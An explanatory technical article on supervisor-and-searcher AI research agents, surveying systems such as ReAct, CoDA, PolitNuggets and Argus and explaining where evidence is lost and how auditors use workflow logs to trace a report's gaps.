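# Supervisor and searcher agents for long research tasks, and how to audit their logs

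## What supervisor and searcher systems are, and what an audit of them asks

A supervisor and searcher system splits an AI research investigation between two language models. The supervisor keeps the plan, assigns search tasks and decides when to stop. The searcher takes a single task, runs queries, opens pages and saves useful passages to a store called the archive. The user gets a written report, usually with citations. An auditor traces the report back through the workflow log, which records the run, to establish what the system looked for, found, read and left out.

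### Agents, tool calls and the ReAct loop

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program lets it act. The model writes a tool call, which is a request, such as a search query, in a fixed format. The program carries out the request and returns the result as text for the model to read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" in an engineering post quoted in Simon Willison's *Anthropic* (2025). The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has to hold the user's question, the model's own earlier words and the tool results the model still needs.

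*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loop that many search agents run on. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting". The model writes a thought, then an action, and then receives the action's result, called an observation. At step t, the model chooses action aₜ based on the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), where o stands for an observation and a for an action. ReAct adds free text to the set of permitted actions, so a thought also counts as an action. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation; it is only added to the context for later steps.

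Yao and colleagues gave their model three actions on Wikipedia. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a named page, or suggests five similar names if the page does not exist. "Lookup" returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, and "finish" submits the answer. For example, if asked when the architect of the Sydney Opera House won the Pritzker Prize, the model might first write that it needs the architect's name, then search for the opera house and read that Jørn Utzon designed it. It then searches for Utzon. If the opening sentences leave out the prize, it looks up "Pritzker" on the same page, finds the year 2003, and finishes. The researchers read a sample of ReAct's failures and attributed 23% of them to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had difficulty recovering.

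### Why long tasks overload a single agent

A long-horizon research task runs the loop for dozens or hundreds of steps. One example from Anthropic's post is naming all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. No single page can be relied on for the whole answer, so an agent has to list the companies, find the current board of each, and notice when two sources disagree because a director has just left. In *Deep Research*, a survey of the field, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that open-ended work of this kind needs more than a single prompt or standard retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and the model answers from them.

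In the plain ReAct loop, every page the agent opens stays in its context. Over hundreds of steps, raw logs pile up and dilute the user's original request (Cai, Lai and colleagues, 2026, *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report*). The model then has to find sparse evidence in the accumulated noise (*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't*, 2026). *CoDA* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem context explosion. In its experiments, performance fell markedly once each retrieval returned about 4,000 tokens, and switching to models with larger context windows did not solve the problem.

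The harm starts well before the context window is full. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models with windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. One of them, GLM-4.7, ran as a single ReAct agent on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, and answered 33.8% correctly. No run hit the context or turn limit, yet in 58.2% of runs the model either gave up or gave a wrong answer while expressing doubt about it in its reasoning. Telling it to keep searching, up to twice per run, reduced that share only to 57.8%.

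Harder questions also produce longer runs, so the link between length and failure proves little by itself. But Xia and colleagues found the same two endings among failed runs on questions that the model usually got right on other attempts, and among runs of similar length, those with more fruitless steps ended this way more often. This suggests that the failed attempts building up in the context are at least part of the cause.

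### Two roles, an archive and a log

Splitting the work keeps raw pages away from the model that holds the plan. The CoDA system of Liu and colleagues is a clean case. Its planner sees only the user's question Q and a list of finished tasks with their short results:

Cₚ = {Q, (task₁, result₁), …, (taskₜ₋₁, resultₜ₋₁)}

The executor starts each task with only the task in its workspace. It retrieves documents, condenses them and returns a brief result to the planner, so the raw documents never enter the planner's context. The same model fills both roles here, so the roles are separated by what each has in its context.

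How much sub-agents help depends on the model. Xia and colleagues compared seven ways of keeping an agent's context short, one of which hands tasks to sub-agents that return only summaries. With the model Qwen3.5, sub-agents raised average accuracy over three benchmarks from 54.4% to 64.9%, the highest of the seven methods. With GLM-4.7, they raised it from 51.8% to 57.5%, the lowest of the seven.

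Teams use different names for these roles. They may call a supervisor a planner, orchestrator or lead agent, and a searcher an executor, worker or subagent. The word "supervisor" can also mislead, because in Cai and colleagues' system the Supervisor is a module that watches for errors, and a "Main Agent" does the planning.

The searcher returns a handoff and an archive for use in the report. The handoff is a message containing the searcher's findings and the questions it could not settle. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a framework of this type, the orchestrator condenses its workers' reports into a summary with references to the evidence, marks the subtask as resolved or unresolved, and lists outstanding gaps if it runs out of time. The archive holds passages in their original wording, each with a link to its source, and is far smaller than what the searcher retrieved. In the system that Zhu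 built to compile political biographies (*PolitNuggets*, 2026), the archive averaged about 30,000 tokens, compared with 300,000 for the raw pages.

The workflow log records, in time order, the supervisor's instructions, the queries, the result lists, the pages the searcher opened, the passages it archived, the handoffs and the final report. An agent's trajectory is the part of the log that contains that agent's sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results.

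### Where these systems came from

The searcher developed from a single model with a text-only browser. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to use commands such as search, follow a link, scroll and quote. The quote command saved an extract with the page's title and domain name, and the model later wrote its answer from these extracts, so WebGPT already had a kind of archive. The model didn't have to manage a growing context, because the program gave it a new written summary of the situation before every command.

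The division into two roles came before the commercial products. In July 2024, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) described in *MindSearch* a WebPlanner that breaks a question into sub-questions and sends each to a WebSearcher. Several searchers can work in parallel, and they reported that the system took in more than 300 pages in under three minutes. They noted that the planner could focus on the question without being distracted by over-long search results. A searcher that saw only its own sub-question could lose useful information, so they also gave it the original question and the answer to the preceding sub-question.

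Google launched Deep Research in its Gemini assistant on 11 December 2024, according to Android Authority's *Gemini's latest tool promises to turn hours of research into mere minutes* (2024). The user approves or revises a research plan, then the system searches repeatedly and writes a report with links to its sources (Google, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*). OpenAI announced its deep research system on 2 February 2025 in *Introducing deep research*, promising a cited report from hundreds of online sources in 5 to 30 minutes. Cai and colleagues classify both systems as single-agent designs.

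Anthropic's research feature, which the company described in June 2025, divides the work between a lead agent and the subagents it sends out. The company reported that this arrangement beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, and that the team of agents answered the board-members question while the single agent failed. Both results come from a vendor testing its own product. The design has since spread to other systems, including CoDA in December 2025 and those of Cai and colleagues, Zhu and *HTN-Orchestrate* in 2026.

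### Five points at which evidence can be lost

Suppose one company on the list appointed a new director last month, and only a regulatory filing records the appointment. The filing can drop out of the investigation at five points.

1. Never searched for. The supervisor asked for names from company websites, and no searcher ran a query that could have led to the filing. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, describe one way this comes about: a workable plan silently ignores a condition in the user's request, such as "full-time" in a search for jobs.
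2. Searched for but not returned. A searcher ran a sensible query, but the filing was missing from the results. The search engine may not have indexed it, or may have ranked it too low. The tool may also have cut the list short before the model saw it. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, therefore distinguish retrieval, when the search engine includes a document among its top results, from exposure, when the document appears in the list shown to the model.
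3. Returned but not opened. The filing was in the list and the searcher passed over it. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed searches, tells its auditor to watch for agents that accept what a search snippet claims without opening the source, and for agents that drop plausible candidates or never compare them.
4. Opened but not archived. The searcher called up the filing and kept nothing from it, or kept the wrong passage. Sometimes the relevant sentence never reached the searcher at all. In the set-up of Xia and colleagues, for instance, the tool that visits a page hands back only the evidence it judges relevant to a stated goal.
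5. Archived but not used. The passage naming the director sits in the archive and the report omits it. Zhan and colleagues count this among what they call noise-induced failures, in which an agent retrieves relevant evidence and then underuses it.

Documents usually follow this order, but they don't have to. An agent can open a page that no result list contained by following a link from another page. A document can also turn up in several searches and be passed over each time, so an audit locates each loss by the furthest point the document reached in the whole run. Li and Zhao count any executed attempt to look inside a paper as opening it, even if the attempt failed, so the model may not have read an "opened" document.

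Most documents that drop out should, because a searcher that opened every result and archived every page would recreate the overload that the split was meant to prevent. A loss matters when the document would have changed the report, and the fix depends on where it was lost. If no query was aimed at the filing, the plan needs changing, but more queries may not help if the searcher saw the filing and skipped it.

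### Why citations cannot replace the log

A report's reference list contains only what got through all five points. Suppose the report on company boards omits a director but cites a page for every name it includes, and every page supports its name. A reader who checks every citation will find no mistake and no sign that a director is missing. A line such as "no further appointments found" doesn't help, because an agent could write it after a thorough search of the filings or after no search at all. Zhu found that agents in one setting missed facts far more often than they made them up.

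Citations can make the gap harder to notice. Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT's answers seemed more authoritative partly because they carried citations, and that the training method encouraged the model to cherry-pick references that human raters would find convincing. Later systems read much more than WebGPT did, and can cite far fewer pages than they visit. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) tries to measure this difference.

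Marking the answer right or wrong does not show where the loss occurred either. Li and Zhao point out that an agent gets the same score whether it never saw the right paper, saw it but did not open it, or opened it and still answered wrongly.

So the auditor needs the log, which in a divided system includes the searcher's trajectory as well as the supervisor's. Liu and colleagues describe their executor as a "black box" to the planner, by design. A handoff that reads "no change to this board" doesn't show the supervisor whether the searcher read the filing, skipped it in a result list or never queried for it. The supervisor's trajectory can show that it requested the right thing, but only the searcher's queries, result lists and page openings can show what happened next.

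Outsiders often cannot get such a record. At launch, OpenAI's product showed users a sidebar with a summary of the steps taken and the sources used. Xia and colleagues left closed models out of their study because vendors usually encrypt the reasoning in the trajectory. Zhan and colleagues wanted to examine commercial systems but found no affordable structured logs, so they wrote software to rebuild the sequence of plans, searches and summaries from the products' web pages. They treat the result as a proxy for the process that the provider exposes, which may leave out some of what the system did.

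## How the supervisor, the searcher and the archive work together

PolitNuggets, the biography-writing system, is easier to inspect than the commercial products because Zhu released its code, its prompts and the web pages it retrieved. Its test set covers 400 people, half of them US legislators and half cabinet politicians from other countries, and more than 10,000 facts about them. Zhu published the work in the July 2026 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but ran the system with Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen-3 in September 2025, and with Grok 4 Fast that November. The largest models of the time were too expensive to use, and newer models may score quite differently.

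A biography takes several rounds of searching because one finding often supplies the words for the next query. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same system, gives the example of an official with a common name. A search for the name plus "government" is of little use. Once the researcher learns that the person was an assistant secretary at the Department of Commerce, a search for that office and a year can find the rest.

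Zhu frames the task as finding as many missing facts as possible within a budget. Let G be the facts about a person that evidence supports, W the facts already on the person's Wikipedia page, and P the facts the system reports. The system should choose its queries q₁, …, q_T so as to

maximise E[Recall(P, G \ W)] subject to c(q₁) + … + c(q_T) ≤ C

Here recall is the share of missing facts that the system finds, c is the cost of a query and C is the budget. The prompts don't include this calculation. Instead, the supervisor estimates what is still missing, and a few simple stopping rules replace the budget.

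### One cycle, step by step

Besides the supervisor, the searcher and the archive, the system has a third agent, the coder, which turns the finished research into structured data. In pseudocode, a whole run looks like this:

```
gaps = starting questions
summary, history, archive = empty

loop:                        # the program allows 100 model calls per run
    gaps, instruction, summary = supervisor(request, history, gaps, summary)
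    if instruction is null: leave the loop

    while the searcher needs more and has searches left:
        results = web_search(must_include, any_of, must_not_include)
        pages   = retrieve_documents(up to 10 URLs from results)
        archive_document(URL, title, summary, labels of relevant passages)
    handoff = handoff_to_supervisor_with_overview(found, lacking, feedback)

    history += instruction, handoff summary, notes on archived documents

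report    = supervisor's final report, from summary and history
biography = coder(report, archive)
```

Suppose the subject is a former minister who left office in 2009 and became an ambassador in 2012, and the system has no information about the years between. The supervisor begins its turn with the user's request, the history of finished search tasks, the gap list and its own running summary. The request includes a codebook, which defines the fields of the final record. The supervisor first updates the summary with the latest findings. The summary should make sense on its own.

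The supervisor then revises the gap list, deleting any gap the searcher has closed and rewriting half-answered ones so that only the missing part remains. Each gap has a counter in square brackets, which the supervisor raises by one if the last task clearly aimed at that gap and failed. For example, the minister's missing years might appear as "[1] position held between 2009 and 2012".

Last, the supervisor either writes one instruction for the searcher or returns null, which ends the search. Under Zhu's prompt, the instruction should cover one narrow main question, such as the exact dates of a single role rather than a complete career history. It restates the overall goal, because the searcher has no other briefing. It must state what information is needed, not how to search for it, so the supervisor can ask what post a minister held in certain years but cannot dictate keywords or name a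 tool. The instruction can still hint at sources. In the one run that Zhu prints in detail, on the Norwegian politician Erik Solheim, the supervisor asked for official Norwegian sources first.

Zhu and colleagues explain the rule as a division of labour between long-range reasoning about what is missing and short-range work on particular sources. The drawback is that the supervisor has no approved way to correct a query that seems badly worded.

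### What the searcher does with an instruction

The searcher builds each query from three lists. Each result must contain every term under "must_include", at least one term under "any_of", and no term under "must_not_include". For the minister, the searcher might require the surname, list "appointed", "adviser" and "envoy" in two languages as alternatives, and exclude the football club of a player with the same name.

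Required terms are risky because a search will miss the right page if that page lacks even one of them. Zhu therefore tells the searcher to start broad, to keep generic words such as "biography" among the alternatives, and to restrict a search to one website only when really necessary. The operator sets a fixed number of searches that the searcher can run per task.

After each search, the searcher chooses up to ten promising addresses and calls retrieve_documents. The program fetches the pages and cuts them into passages, each with its own label. To save evidence, the searcher calls archive_document with the page's address and title, the labels of the relevant passages and a short note on how the page bears on the task. Because the model points to passages by label instead of retyping them, the archive can keep the source's exact wording. The model writes the note itself, and the note can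 be wrong even when the passage is right. The archive also stores the time of retrieval, according to Zhu and colleagues, and the system can consult the archive when two sources contradict each other.

The task ends with the handoff, in which the searcher reports its findings, its open questions and feedback on the search. The feedback covers which required terms performed badly, which alternatives worked and which languages the searcher used.

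The supervisor may never see this search feedback, because its prompt lists what each entry in the history contains and the feedback is not on the list. Even if the supervisor saw it, the ban on keywords would keep it out of the next instruction. A second attempt at the minister's missing years can therefore repeat the queries that failed in the first, unless the program passes the feedback on by a route not described in the prompts.

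### From evidence to a structured record

The coder uses the supervisor's final report and the archived passages to fill in a record with fixed fields such as organisation, position and time range. It does no searching. Zhu includes the report to establish the overall order of a career and settle ambiguities, such as which of two people with the same name held a post. The passages add details that a summary tends to drop, such as the month of an appointment or the exact official title.

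The supervisor's prompt includes an instruction to write a final report when the search ends, but the required output has fields only for the gap list, the next instruction and the running summary. The log therefore needs to record where the text that reached the coder came from.

### When the search stops

The supervisor can end a run on its own judgement. It should do so when it has answered the request sufficiently, or when the remaining gaps are minor, of low value or have no attempts left. The system has no separate test of what counts as minor, so a supervisor that wrongly judges a gap to be minor can end the run without finding the missing fact and still follow the rules.

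*Don't Stop Early* (2026) identifies premature stopping as one of three recurring failures in simple multi-agent research systems. It proposes defining, before each research step, what evidence would be sufficient, and keeping the agents working until they have it. This would help when the supervisor closes a gap too soon. But if the web cannot answer a question, the agents would never find sufficient evidence, so such a system still needs a fixed limit.

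One of the two fixed limits in PolitNuggets allows three focused attempts on each gap, so that a single unanswerable question can't use up the run. An attempt is one searcher task, which can contain several queries. After the third failure, the supervisor stops assigning tasks for the gap, but the gap stays on the list so that a reader can see it.

The limit on attempts causes the most trouble for facts that are hardest to find. An attempt made before a useful clue turned up counts the same as one made after it, and the prompt has no rule for reopening a closed gap. If the searcher tries three times to find out what the minister did from 2009 to 2012, and a later task on the minister's family mentions a move to Geneva, the supervisor may no longer pursue the question even though it now has a good lead.

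The counter is ambiguous. In the prompt's example it runs from 1 to 3, and a gap whose counter "would exceed 3" is closed to new tasks. So "[3]" may mark a gap with two failures and one attempt left, or one with three failures and none left. An auditor has to count the instructions in the log to tell which.

The supervisor also keeps this count itself by following its prompt, which models do not do reliably. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents on a source that kept failing. Agents given a budget in the prompt tended to work until it ran out. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 actions moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and roughly doubled their calls to the failing source, with no gain in success. The researchers also considered whether agents lose count, and found that they still did not stop on the count. Several of the models had only 7 or 8 billion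 parameters, so a stronger supervisor may do better, but it is safer to have the program keep the count.

The program does enforce the second limit, of 100 model calls per run. Reaching this limit can be worse than leaving gaps open, because the run may end without a report. Zhu tried GPT-5-mini in the system and dropped it because it often searched in repetitive loops and had not finished when the calls ran out. The three-attempt rule evidently didn't prevent those loops, either because the model ignored it or because the loops happened inside a single searcher task, which the gap counter doesn't cover.

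Other models usually finished. The Solheim run took 31 calls. Zhu's statistics cover only completed biographies, between 370 and 390 of the 400 depending on the model and setting. If the missing runs include some that hit the cap, the averages leave out some of the system's worst failures.

### How much the archive adds

Zhu tested the archive by removing it. The supervisor then had only the searcher's summaries to rely on, and the event-level F1 score fell by about 0.05.

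F1 combines precision and recall. If P is the set of facts in a biography and G′ the set of facts that count as correct, then

precision = |P ∩ G′| / |P|

recall = |P ∩ G′| / |G′|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. At the event level, a career fact counts as correct if the role, organisation and years are correct. The stricter attribute level also requires the exact title, and start and end months accurate to within a month.

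Suppose a person has 25 findable facts, about the average in the test set. A biography that lists 20 facts, 18 of them correct, has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.80. If it loses two of the correct facts, F1 drops to 0.74. Removing the archive therefore lowers F1 about as much as losing two correct facts from a biography like this one.

Zhu attributes the drop to lossy summaries, because without stored passages the agent invented connections or failed to link related facts. Two later studies of other systems make this plausible. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) took the messages that sub-agents send to an orchestrator and removed the account of progress, the request for a change of plan and the supporting tool results, one at a time. Each removal lowered the success rate on GAIA2, an agent benchmark, and removing the tool results lowered it most. Without them,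 the orchestrator could not judge whether a sub-agent's report was reliable.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured what happens when agents pass written notes down a chain. All six models in the study lost knowledge at the handoffs. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, and it disappeared when each new summary was written from the original record. Those agents had to work out their knowledge for themselves, which is harder than copying dates from a web page. But the PolitNuggets supervisor also writes each summary from the previous one, adding the latest findings. Much of the archive's value may be that it lets the coder return to the original passages.

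Removing the archive takes the passages away from both the supervisor and the coder, though, so the test can't show whether the drop comes from worse decisions during the search or from missing detail at the end.

The scoring may also exaggerate the drop. When a system reports a fact that is not yet in the reference set, a judge model accepts it only if a passage in that system's archive supports it. A version without an archive has no such passages, so if Zhu scored it by the same rule, some of its correct discoveries would have counted as errors.

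### The archive against the raw pages

A model with a large context window could skip the archive and read every retrieved page in full. Zhu tested this with the evidence from Grok's runs. Each of the four models wrote biographies once from Grok's archive, about 30,000 tokens on average, and once from the full pages it was drawn from, about 300,000. The table gives event-level F1, first for US politicians and then for the others. The first column shows each model's score when it ran the whole system itself, starting from the person's Wikipedia page.

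| Model | Own full run | From Grok's archive | From Grok's raw pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.768 / 0.712 | 0.626 / 0.616 | 0.538 / 0.539 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.638 / 0.679 | 0.667 / 0.674 | 0.621 / 0.655 |
| Qwen-3 225B | 0.499 / 0.440 | 0.621 / 0.595 | 0.560 / 0.551 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 0.510 / 0.412 | 0.572 / 0.554 | 0.551 / 0.528 |

Biographies written from the archive scored higher than those written from the raw pages in all eight comparisons, by between 0.02 and 0.09. The difference was largest for Grok. The raw pages contain every archived passage and much more, so the extra text made the biographies worse.

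The advantage is less consistent for fine detail. At the attribute level, the raw pages scored higher in two of the eight comparisons, with Gemini on non-US politicians (0.455 against 0.449) and with the smaller Qwen on US politicians (0.349 against 0.329). The searcher may have left out passages that contained some exact titles and months.

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar comparison, with biographies written from Wikipedia pages as the baseline. Selected passages raised F1 by 10.4 percentage points, and the full pages raised it by 4.5. Recall also fell as the input grew longer. The two papers share an author and a system, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

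Both comparisons may be biased towards the archive. The judge model checks new facts against archived passages, so a correct fact that appears only in the raw pages can count as an error. The average set of raw pages is also too long for Qwen's context window of 256,000 tokens.

The inputs may also have differed less in size than the round averages suggest. Dividing the companion paper's token totals by its 398 politicians gives, for Grok, about 129,000 input tokens per politician with raw pages and 59,000 with selected passages. For the larger Qwen, the figures are 74,000 and 61,000. If the program shortened long inputs before passing them to the models, the models did not receive all of the raw pages.

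In the first column of the table, Grok scored 0.768 on US politicians when it ran the whole system and 0.626 when it had only the archive from those same runs. The full run also gave the coder the supervisor's report, so the report appears to contain a good deal that a model cannot easily reconstruct from separate passages. On these figures, the report helps Grok more than the archive does, although the two tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison. Zhu also warns that the fixed inputs came from the agents' own searches, and does not conclude that active searching generally beats reading a fixed set of documents.

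The two Qwen models show the reverse pattern. The larger one scored 0.499 on US politicians with its own searches and 0.621 when it read Grok's archive. Much of its trouble was in searching, since it could extract the facts once Grok had found them. So giving one model another model's archive is an easy way to tell poor searching from poor reading.

### Steps, tokens and money

Zhu ran Grok and Gemini from two starting points: the person's Wikipedia text, or only a name, in which case the system had to build the biography from other sources. The steps and tokens per person in this table are from Zhu, and the costs are from Zhu and colleagues.

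| Model and start | Search steps | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, with Wikipedia | 11.2 | 395,000 | $0.15 |
| Grok, without | 14.5 | 461,000 | $0.18 |
| Gemini, with Wikipedia | 13.5 | 770,000 | $0.65 |
| Gemini, without | 18.0 | 1,063,000 | $0.79 |

Grok was cheaper and performed better in the full system. When the Wikipedia page was missing, Gemini made up for it mostly by searching more, and its token use rose by 38%, compared with 17% for Grok. The Qwen runs cost $0.27 per person with the larger model and $0.09 with the smaller one.

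The token counts in the table should be read with some caution. The companion paper's totals for the runs with Wikipedia work out to about 716,000 tokens per person for Grok and 1.9 million for Gemini, roughly double the table's figures. The costs are based on those higher totals.

The PolitNuggets project, including development and failed trials, cost about $3,750 in fees to outside services. Around 300,000 searches cost $300 and page retrieval cost $50, so about nine-tenths of the money went to running models. The searcher uses most of the tokens (89% in the Solheim run), so the first places to look for savings are how many pages it opens and how long it keeps them in its context.

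### What the supervisor cannot see

The supervisor gets most of its information about the web from the searcher's reports. Zhu and colleagues describe these reports as packets of source details, summaries and extracted passages. The supervisor can check a claim in a handoff against the passage the searcher saved, but it cannot check the searcher's choice of what to save.

Those choices discard a lot. For each US politician, Grok ran about 11 searches, got 153 results and took useful material from 22 addresses. Some of the other results were surely duplicates or irrelevant, but the supervisor cannot determine how many.

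*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, warns that a worker's result is lost if it never reaches whatever writes the final verdict. PolitNuggets offers some protection because a fact can move forward through either the handoff or the archive. The coder reads the archive directly, so a passage the supervisor overlooked can still reach the biography.

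The request that starts each run contains two defaults that can turn a failed search into a statement of fact. The system must treat a person as alive unless it finds definite information about a death, and it must leave no gaps in the career timeline, writing "Unemployed" for years without work. If three attempts to find the minister's position between 2009 and 2012 fail, the supervisor's list would still show it as an open question, but the finished biography could record the minister as unemployed.

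## Choosing a design: one searcher or many, summaries or evidence graphs, two roles or one

PolitNuggets runs one searcher at a time and gives its supervisor a short written handoff after each task. Other systems run dozens of searchers at once, collect the findings in a graph, or use a single agent for the whole job. These choices affect the cost and quality of the research and determine what an auditor can recover from the log.

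### One searcher at a time or many in parallel

Anthropic's research feature uses a lead agent and three to five searchers that run in parallel. Before starting the searchers, the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory, because the program cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. Each searcher receives an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and task boundaries, and can use three or more tools at the same time. In the passages Willison quotes, Anthropic credits this parallel work with cutting research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

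In early versions of Anthropic's system, agents started 50 subagents for simple queries, kept looking for sources that did not exist, and distracted one another with constant updates. Human testers also noticed that the agents preferred content farms, which write pages to rank well in search engines, over academic PDFs. Anthropic dealt with these faults mainly by rewriting the prompts.

Anthropic measured the 90.2% gain by comparing Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents with Opus 4 working alone. It reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. If the test followed that pattern, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from more searching rather than from dividing the work among agents.

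LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes an open version of the same design. A model first condenses the user's conversation into a research brief. A supervisor then decides whether the brief contains independent topics. If it does, the supervisor gives each topic to a sub-agent with its own context. When the findings cover the brief, one model call writes the whole report. An earlier version had sub-agents write sections in parallel, which was fast but produced disjointed reports.

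LangChain moved to separate searchers after watching a single agent compare the safety work of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The agent sent one query per company, received all the results as a single long text, and did the same in the next round. It had to keep material on all three companies in its context while choosing each new query, and it ran fewer searches on each topic before deciding it had finished. LangChain gives no figures for this, but an agent working this way could plausibly produce a report that covers every topic thinly.

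Extra searchers help little if they all look for the same thing. In *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a single searcher run answered 55.0% of BrowseComp questions correctly, and taking the majority answer of eight independent runs raised this only to 56.2%. With two stronger models, the majority of eight did worse than a single run, scoring 60.0% against 64.0% with one model and 67.0% against 70.2% with the other. The researchers attribute this to parallel runs finding the same evidence. On hard questions, a vote can also discard the answer from the only run that found the right page.

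A single agent can also search in parallel. The agent in *Search More, Think Less* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) makes about 3.5 tool calls per step. It scored 44.6% on BrowseComp in an average of 60 steps, while MiroThinker, which makes one call per step, scored 41.2% in 206. Multiplying steps by calls per step gives about 210 tool calls for each system, so the parallel agent took fewer model turns but did about as much searching.

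A single agent working step by step leaves the simplest log to audit, because everything it found is in one sequence. The log must also show what was still in the agent's context at each step. When its history reaches 128,000 tokens, the OPPO agent revises its plan and drops everything that came before, so a page it read early on may not have influenced a later decision.

Parallel searchers leave several sequences that overlap in time, so an auditor has to reconstruct what each searcher had seen at a given moment. For example, one searcher may read a filing that names a new director while another, without access to that filing, finds the same name elsewhere and dismisses it as irrelevant. In LangChain's system, the auditor also has to check an extra model call that removes irrelevant pages and failed tool calls from a sub-agent's findings before it reports. Removing the failed calls helps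 the supervisor, but an auditor needs them to distinguish a search that broke from one that never ran.

### Passing up short reports

CoDA passes only a short result from its executor to its planner. Liu and colleagues tested it with a small, 3-billion-parameter model that answered questions using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. On average across seven question sets, its answers exactly matched the reference answers 40.7% of the time. AutoRefine, which the researchers treat as CoDA without the two roles, scored 38.0%. AutoRefine is a separate method, so it may differ from CoDA in other ways, but adding the two roles to a third system, Search-R1, also raised its score from 31.2% to 37.5%.

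CoDA's advantage over AutoRefine grew as each search returned more documents. When the number rose from 3 to 30, AutoRefine's F1 score fell from 0.49 to 0.24, while CoDA's stayed roughly level.

*SCAD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) enforces the separation between planner and worker by giving them different tools. Only the planner can assign subtasks or end the run, and only a worker can search or open pages. A worker can add up to 16,384 tokens to its own transcript before it has to report its results and remaining uncertainties. Unlike CoDA's executor, it sees the user's original question.

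SCAD beat the strongest rival training method by 4.48 percentage points on text questions, but that gain comes from the training method, so it is weak evidence for short reports themselves. A side experiment gives more direct evidence, because it tested whether removing old material makes a good step easier to recognise. The researchers gave a model pairs of correct and incorrect next steps, once with the whole history and once with only the current subtask. By the 24th interaction, the model's preference for the correct step was about three times as strong when it saw only the subtask.

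Short reports show the auditor all the information the planner had when it made a decision. They omit what the searcher rejected, so the program has to save each searcher's workspace separately if an auditor is to check the rejected material later.

The final answer is a poor guide to the quality of the searchers' reports. In a test on 200 questions, Wu and colleagues found that 26.49% of subtasks either succeeded in a run that failed or failed in a run that succeeded.

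### Argus and its evidence graph

Argus collects the findings of all its searchers in one graph. Its supervisor, which Zhang and colleagues call the Navigator, gives each searcher a single query. The searcher runs an ordinary ReAct loop with three actions: "search" returns ten results, "visit" returns extracts from a page, and "answer" ends the task. It cannot see the graph or the other searchers. Its whole trajectory goes back to the Navigator, which turns it into nodes and links:

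G = (E, C, A), where A ⊆ (E ∪ C) × C × {+1, −1}

E is the set of evidence nodes, each holding a finding and the address of its source. C is the set of claim nodes, which hold tentative conclusions, including each searcher's proposed answer. A is the set of links, each running from evidence or a claim to another claim and marked +1 for support or −1 for contradiction. The links cannot form a loop, so a claim cannot end up supporting itself.

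Suppose a filing names a new director, while the company's website still lists the old board. Both pages become evidence nodes. The claim that the director has joined the board gets a supporting link from the filing and a contradicting link from the website. The Navigator merges evidence from the same URL, so a claim doesn't look better supported just because several searchers found the same page.

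After each round, the Navigator labels every claim as supported, contradicted or unverified. It uses its own judgement here, with no fixed rule such as "two sources are enough". It then looks over the whole graph and writes a batch of follow-up queries:

- for an unverified claim, a search for an independent source
- for a contradicted claim, a search for an authoritative source that could settle the conflict
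- for a part of the question that no claim addresses, a direct search on that part

A separate searcher takes each query, and the results go into the graph. The cycle ends when the Navigator decides the graph is complete or when the budget runs out. The Navigator then clears its working context and writes the answer from the question and a condensed view of the graph.

In one printed example, the task was to find who received a "special mention" in the acknowledgments of a thesis submitted between 2018 and 2020. The clues included an award the thesis's author had won. The first searcher found a student who seemed to fit and gave that student's name as the answer. The Navigator marked the claim unverified because nothing had confirmed the thesis's date or a clue about two book chapters. It sent three follow-up queries, including one for other students who fitted the clues. That search led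 to a different student's 2019 thesis, whose acknowledgments contained the right name. Another search showed that the first student's thesis was from 2023.

The researchers trained the Navigator to make its follow-up searches useful. For each training run, a judge model scores one answer written from the graph before the follow-ups (R_before) and one written after them (R_after). The reward is

R = R_after + 0.5 × (R_after − R_before), limited to the range 0 to 1

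An answer that improves from 0.2 to 0.6 earns 0.8, while one that stays at 0.6 earns 0.6. This bonus for improvement has an effect only if the judge gives partial marks. If the judge gave only 0 or 1, the limit would cancel the bonus, since every correct final answer would earn 1 and every wrong one 0.

### What Argus gains, and from what

Across eight benchmarks, the Navigator raised the searcher's score by an average of 5.5 points when it started with one searcher and 12.7 points when it started with eight. With 64 searchers, Argus reached 86.2% on BrowseComp, just above the 85.9% reported for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 64 searchers used 25.6 million tokens, and the Navigator wrote its answer from a view of 21,500 tokens, about 1,200 times fewer.

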